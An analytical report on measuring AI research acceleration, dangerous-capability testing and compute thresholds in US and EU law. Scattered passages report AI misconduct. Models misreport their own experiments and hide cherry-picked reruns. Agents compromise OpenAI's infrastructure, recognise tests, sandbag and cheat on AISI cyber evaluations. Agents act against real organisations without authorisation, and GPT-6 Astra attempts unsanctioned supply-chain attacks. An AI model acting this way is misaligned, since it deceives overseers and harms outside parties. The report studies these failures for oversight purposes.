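The average hides very uneven results. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they delegated three checks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement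 in the agents. OpenAI's mix did change between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, and the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends the night repeating a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a fault. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement, although they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

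Anthropic measures the share of its research work that AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does it entirely by itself). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

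By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The 26% figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's 46% because the two companies measure different things. OpenAI counts successes among tasks that researchers chose to hand over, while Anthropic weights tasks by how much human time they take and includes work that nobody delegated.

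### Epoch AI's test of invention

Most of this evidence concerns pieces of research, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a whole project. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a good existing method for post-training and told each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

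Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and for parts of the method that were outside the rules. Fable 5's method did not usefully improve performance.

The models' write-ups were misleading. Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The reruns are described in Fable 5's records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as more original than they were. Anyone using such an agent for research would have to check all its results, which would use up some of the time saved.

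Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

The test, which Epoch AI calls *InnovationEval*, covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on a different one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, another small study, supports the same conclusion. In its two cases, agents worked for six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

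These failures are compatible with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks, set the goals and decide what to do with the results. In Epoch AI's test, the agent had to do all of that itself. Suppose a project has ten tasks that would each take a person two to four hours, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each. It would complete all ten in about one project in 2,400. Even at 79% per task, it would finish only about one project in eleven. If a person repaired each failure, the same agent might save days of work.

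### Task share and overall speed-up

Headlines about automated research often give a share of tasks, but how fast research moves also depends on the tasks that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 80% of a 100-day project becomes ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before.

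| Share of work affected | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 80% | 2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 80% | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 80% | takes no time at all | 5-fold |
| 95% | 10-fold | 6.9-fold |

In the example, the unchanged work grows from a fifth of the project to about 70% of it. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's effort and becoming the bottleneck. By the same formula, even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, Anthropic's research would become only 1.35 times faster. The company could still gain much more from AI, because people use it at the level of collaboration or above in over 90% of the work.

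The formula assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions. In reality they can change how they work, for instance by writing extra code to avoid a slow manual check. Kwa (2026) allowed for this in estimating what coding agents had done for Anthropic, whose contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives:

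8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

On those assumptions, each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much, compared with 1.8 times if the proportions are fixed and coding is eight times faster. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people may ask it for things they barely need. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Research also needs computing power, and a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for chips to run it. Kwa borrows a formula in which overall progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, the 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research about 1.8-fold. In the same month, one company could therefore produce eight times as much code and get nearly three times the output per researcher, while its research moved less than twice as fast.

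*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the pace of AI progress directly. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

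The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. This was not a controlled experiment, since nobody could observe Anthropic over the same months without AI. The finding also applied only to well-defined tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that restriction and summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

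### Risks these measures show and hide

Measures of research speed drew attention to how AI progress can speed itself up. If AI halves the time needed to build a better model, that model arrives sooner and may shorten the work on the one after it. Whether this continues depends on the supply of chips and how quickly new ideas get harder to find, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If the acceleration continued, governments would have less time to study each model before the next one arrived. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that a company could gain a decisive advantage by automating first, which gives it a reason to remove people from the process.

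The same measures make effects on jobs easier to see than exam scores did, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use work that people were paid for. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. But the trade was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. The share of tasks that AI can do also doesn't convert directly into a share of jobs, because someone has to set the goals and check the results.

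A measure of AI's contribution can miss acceleration from other sources. Anthropic has used AI doubling the company's pace of progress as a warning threshold. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's compute grew eightfold in two years while AI multiplied its researchers' output 3.5 times, progress would be about five times faster by the time the company reached that threshold. Growth in compute would account for much of the difference, but people outside the company would have to cope with the full speedup.

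Speed figures can also miss dangerous events inside a company. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, an incident that a count of completed tasks would not show. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents in use there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

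Research records leave out misuse by outsiders, such as a fraud gang using a cheap released model, because the records cover only employees with good tools and plenty of chips. A model could also become much better at one harmful task without making AI research any faster.

### Who holds the data

Outsiders can't reproduce a figure for research speed without access to a company's records. OpenAI decides which sessions to analyse and publish, and Anthropic's index relies on Claude to rate work that Claude helped to do. The companies have reasons to want a high figure. Rapid progress appeals to investors, customers and recruits, and it supports the case for slowing down, which both companies' leaders were making. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company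 published its September figures. The companies also have a reason to want a low figure, because a company that admits to crossing its own warning threshold may face demands for stricter precautions.

Anthropic's August figures show how much wording can matter near such a line. Publicly, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

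METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI favours legally requiring companies to track such progress publicly, one of several proposals for regulating the pace of AI research.

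## Tests for specific dangerous abilities

Figures for research speed, like the earlier headline metrics, describe AI's general progress. But a health ministry worried about engineered pathogens, or a bank worried about hackers, needs to know about one particular ability. Companies and governments have therefore added dangerous-capability tests, each aimed at a single harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks these tests above training compute and benchmarks as evidence of what a model can do, but also as the most expensive of the three.

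Nobody has found a sensible way to combine the results of a hacking test and a virology test, so these tests have never produced a headline metric. They probably influence how companies protect their strongest models more than any headline metric does.

### From a threat to a decision

Testers start by describing a threat, such as a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. They then ask what the gang lacks. If it can already get into one employee's computer, it may be unable to take control of the whole network from there. The testers build a practice network and see whether a model can complete that step.

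Testers want to see the best the model can do, so they give it suitable tools, a large token budget and several attempts, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Researchers call this elicitation. The developer compares the result with a level it wrote down beforehand. If the model reaches that level, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, such as monitoring use, limiting access or guarding the model's weights more closely against theft.

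A model that clearly passes a test has the ability, at least under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might have passed with better tools. Developers therefore sometimes act when they can't rule out that a model has reached a given level of ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stricter protections against misuse for weapons before it had established that the model needed them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber ability.

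### Levels at three companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Each category has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate ones. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

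Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, it added one to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list five months earlier and left it to other policies. The same model could therefore have triggered a formal review for manipulation at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

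Anthropic has rewritten its framework most often. The first version, from September 2023, paired levels of ability with required protections. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth version in under five months, has been in force since July 8. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and provides for risk reports with outside review.

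Some revision of thresholds is reasonable as researchers learn which abilities matter, but a threshold gives no protection if the company can rewrite it whenever a model gets close. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

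The companies also differ on how much automation of AI research should count as dangerous.

| Company and date | Level for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | The model works as a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
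| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates, or a model fully automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

A sustained doubling would reach Anthropic's level but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so someone has to judge what "substantially" means.

Companies also have to decide whether a level applies to one model or to their research as a whole. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published a document saying it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are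 compatible, but a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong idea.

### Cybersecurity: the UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a series of hacking tests of increasing difficulty. The first were questions, followed by short puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

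A real attack joins many such steps together, so AISI built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do it, in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed both ranges in May.

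By July an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had also completed The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. Even occasional success matters, though, because anyone can download Kimi K3.

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for office work, administration and research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that each model began with network access but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no further guidance.

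AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and published the results on December 1.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
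| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Dangerous-capability tests saturate like other benchmarks. Zero Energy can still show whether weaker models are catching up, but it now distinguishes the two Astra models only by speed and cost.

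AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence that the models can break into a more secure network without human help, by routes nobody planted. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence that the result was not luck, although a model with a true success rate of about 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row one time in twenty.

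AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public should not get the same performance from GPT-6.2 Astra. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected machines more directly than AISI had intended. The range was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

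The missing defenders are probably the most important of these conditions. A security team might notice 15 hours of experiments on its servers and disconnect the attacker. Adding AI defenders to other simulated networks reduced attackers' success by 0% to 55%, so it is hard to guess what defenders would have done in Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in such tests. Some of the conditions limited the models, though. AISI thinks better software around them, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve their results.

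AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition, which concerns new attacks on well-defended targets. The public evidence is weaker for the first part, which concerns unknown flaws in many real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only approximate for AI.

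### Biology: how much a model helps a novice

In a hacking test, the model can carry out the whole attack. A chatbot can't grow a virus, so biology testers want to know how much more a person achieves in the laboratory with the model than without it, a difference they call uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, because much of what a chatbot tells a beginner is also in textbooks and on the web. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat.

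*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, held from June to August 2025. One group used language models and the other used the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. The whole workflow was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

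The individual tasks were a little more informative. The group with language models succeeded more often on four of the five, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without them. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled a novice's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

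Models of that period already did well on biology benchmarks, so this modest result is a reason not to infer laboratory danger from benchmark scores. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers can test a new model on a simulated network in a few days, but a laboratory trial takes months, and several new models may come out before anyone has analysed the data.

Uplift trials can miss other kinds of help. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tools will protect people less than it appears to.

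### Why a low score is weak evidence

A small token budget alone can make a model look much less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens per attempt, and 16 with 100 million. Raising the budget takes no technical skill, and AISI found no sign that the gains were levelling off.

Testers can respond by raising the budget, showing how scores change with it and treating the best score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. This makes a low score more believable, but an attacker may have months to find a better approach, and testers can't try every approach. A developer that waits for proof of danger will therefore tend to act too late, while acting whenever danger can't be ruled out will restrict some harmless models. I think most people would accept those unnecessary restrictions more readily for weapons than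 for ordinary programming help.

Another problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may do this more often than it believes, and lists this as a limit of its safety case. In one AISI experiment, an agent in a sealed-off test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. AISI has also tried ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. The testers could not reliably identify such models, although a little training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability.

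Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read the records of successful runs before trusting the scores.

### Late results and self-grading

Test results come late in development, and outside testers might not publish theirs until after a launch. AISI published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can test unfinished versions and leave a safety margin, which is the purpose of the early-warning tests in Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic went further in November by acting on a forecast of its future models. A forecast comes early enough to be useful, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a test.

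Developers mostly decide for themselves which level a model has reached. Toh and Jain note that this is fast but lacks independent verification, and they would have an outside body decide instead. Self-grading is not always lenient, since OpenAI gave its own model the company's most severe cyber rating. But OpenAI also defined that rating, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough for a public release.

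*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends outside evaluation on the principle of "trust but verify". AISI's work shows that this is practical when a company cooperates. OpenAI gave AISI a model before release, with the safeguards off. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models later, so nobody can yet use Zero Energy to tell whether Anthropic's or Google's best models are more or less dangerous than OpenAI's.

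### Harms on the list and harms off it

These tests made particular dangers much easier to see. A hospital or a bank can act on the finding that the model took over a hardened network for $168, but not on a gain of a few points on a general index. On the day AISI published the result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI was changing the risk for all organisations.

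A test can still miss harm in the field it covers. OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws and new attacks on strong defences. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and none of the weaknesses involved were new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap access to models. Attackers were doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, which is not measured by a test of the hardest attack a model can carry out.

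Harms that nobody has thought of have no test. General measures offer some protection, because a large jump in overall ability is a reason to look for new dangers. The California report also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, so that regulators can learn about problems that testers did not foresee. Both methods reveal dangers more slowly than a good test would, and incident reporting works only after somebody has been harmed or nearly harmed.

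Capability tests also don't measure what a model is disposed to do on its own, because the tester tells it to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI had its own incident, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

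AISI then tested for this tendency separately. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes scenarios in which another AI model simulates the surrounding computer systems and researchers check whether the model under test goes beyond its instructions. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI ran these tests without cyber safeguards, which it thinks would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

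## How the numbers were written into law

The main laws on the most capable AI models use training compute to decide which models they cover. None uses a hacking test, an exam score or a time horizon for this, though some let regulators consider test results afterwards. Most of the thresholds come from an American executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

### The executive order of October 2023

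President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could also do serious harm. Companies had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the model's weights, and the results of testers' attempts to make the model do something dangerous. These provisions did not ban any model or require a licence.

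To meet the order's definition, such a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to be good, or easily modified to become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked dangerous answers. The size condition excluded few leading models, since GPT-3 had met it in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. But it could have excluded a small model trained for a long time, no matter how dangerous it was.

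A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it had to report, because there was no agreed way to measure "serious risk". The order therefore set thresholds that a company could calculate:

- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train any model
- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data
- a peak of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in one data centre

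Counting integer operations prevents developers from leaving some of their arithmetic out of the total by doing it in whole numbers. The cluster threshold is also consistent with the general one, because a cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. Anyone who had to report a cluster could therefore train a model that they would also have to report.

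All three numbers were placeholders that applied only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions itself, which it was then supposed to update regularly. The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the figure has no strong technical basis, and notes that no model on the market had reached it when Biden signed the order. The biological threshold was within reach of existing models. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM, from mid-2023, has 100 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula.

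President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AGORA database of AI laws lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month. If so, no model on the market exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force, although companies also had to report models they were still planning.

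### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

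Training compute is therefore evidence of high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone builds a better model, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold. It says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks.

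The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was set at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models. At the time, a handful of companies made such models, and training one at the threshold was estimated to cost tens of millions of euros.

A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure. They do not bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. A developer should estimate the model's total compute before the main training run starts. If it expects the total to pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it arrived at the estimate. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%.

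With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. It must prove this, and the most useful evidence is benchmark results, actual or forecast, that show the model is well behind the leading ones. The developer can't succeed by promising good safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk and not as proof that there is none. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, those duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

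This right should become more valuable to developers just above the threshold as the most advanced models use more training compute. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 40 times as much, so the developer of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model today has a much better chance of showing that it is not among the most advanced.

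The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or the cost, time and energy spent on training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the criteria also include benchmark results and the model's reach, one marker of which is 10,000 registered business users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

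Designation could bring a small model with unusual abilities under the rules, but somebody has to notice the model first. Designation also applies only to general-purpose models. A model that only designs DNA sequences would probably fall outside this part of the Act, however dangerous its designs. The American order had a threshold specifically for such models.

Article 51 allows the Commission to change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other systemic-risk criteria. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts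 and EU governments had urged one. The figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026.

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

A model can pose systemic risk under the Act only if it is general-purpose. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines convert this into compute, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission preferred compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, so the rule needs only one threshold.

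Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that some of its original example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The final figure is based on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size would take only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for most of the Commission's examples. One of the eight has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

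That model passes 10^23 even though it has fewer than a billion parameters, while another with 3.8 billion falls short. The compute criterion and the recital's remark about size therefore conflict in both cases.

The guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose, but what the model can do may override it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be.

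Under another rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the new version, as its "provider", if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently big enough to qualify.

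### A worked classification

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a dense text model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them synthetic. To produce the synthetic text, the company generated five trillion tokens with an earlier model of the same size and kept the best one trillion. It did not publish any of this text. It then improved the new model through reinforcement learning.

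| What counts | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic text, including discarded drafts | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | the company's estimate | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.12 × 10^25 |

The company can leave out its safety tests, its failed experiments and any recomputation it did to save memory. It could also have left out the synthetic text if that text had been publicly available.

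The model writes text and its training compute is far above 10^23 FLOP, so it is general-purpose. Its compute is also above 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the company must notify the Commission. Pre-training alone would have left it below that threshold. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would also have put the model below the threshold, while staying within the permitted 30% error.

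A medical software firm then downloads the weights and trains the model further on 50 billion tokens of clinical text:

6 × 100 billion × 50 billion = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

A third of the original compute is about 3.7 × 10^24, more than a hundred times what the firm used, so the firm does not become the provider of the modified model. It would have to train on about 6.2 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. If the Lyon company had done the same medical training itself, the result would count under the guidelines as a later stage of the same model, and the extra compute would be added to the total.

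A third company uses the model as a teacher. The model writes a trillion tokens, and the company trains a student with eight billion parameters on them, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They count the compute used to write the text, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, only towards the systemic-risk threshold, and the total is still far below that. To determine whether the student is general-purpose, they count only the compute that directly adjusted its parameters, which is below 10^23 FLOP. These rules would therefore not cover the student unless it proved unusually versatile.

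### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a version of such a model that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

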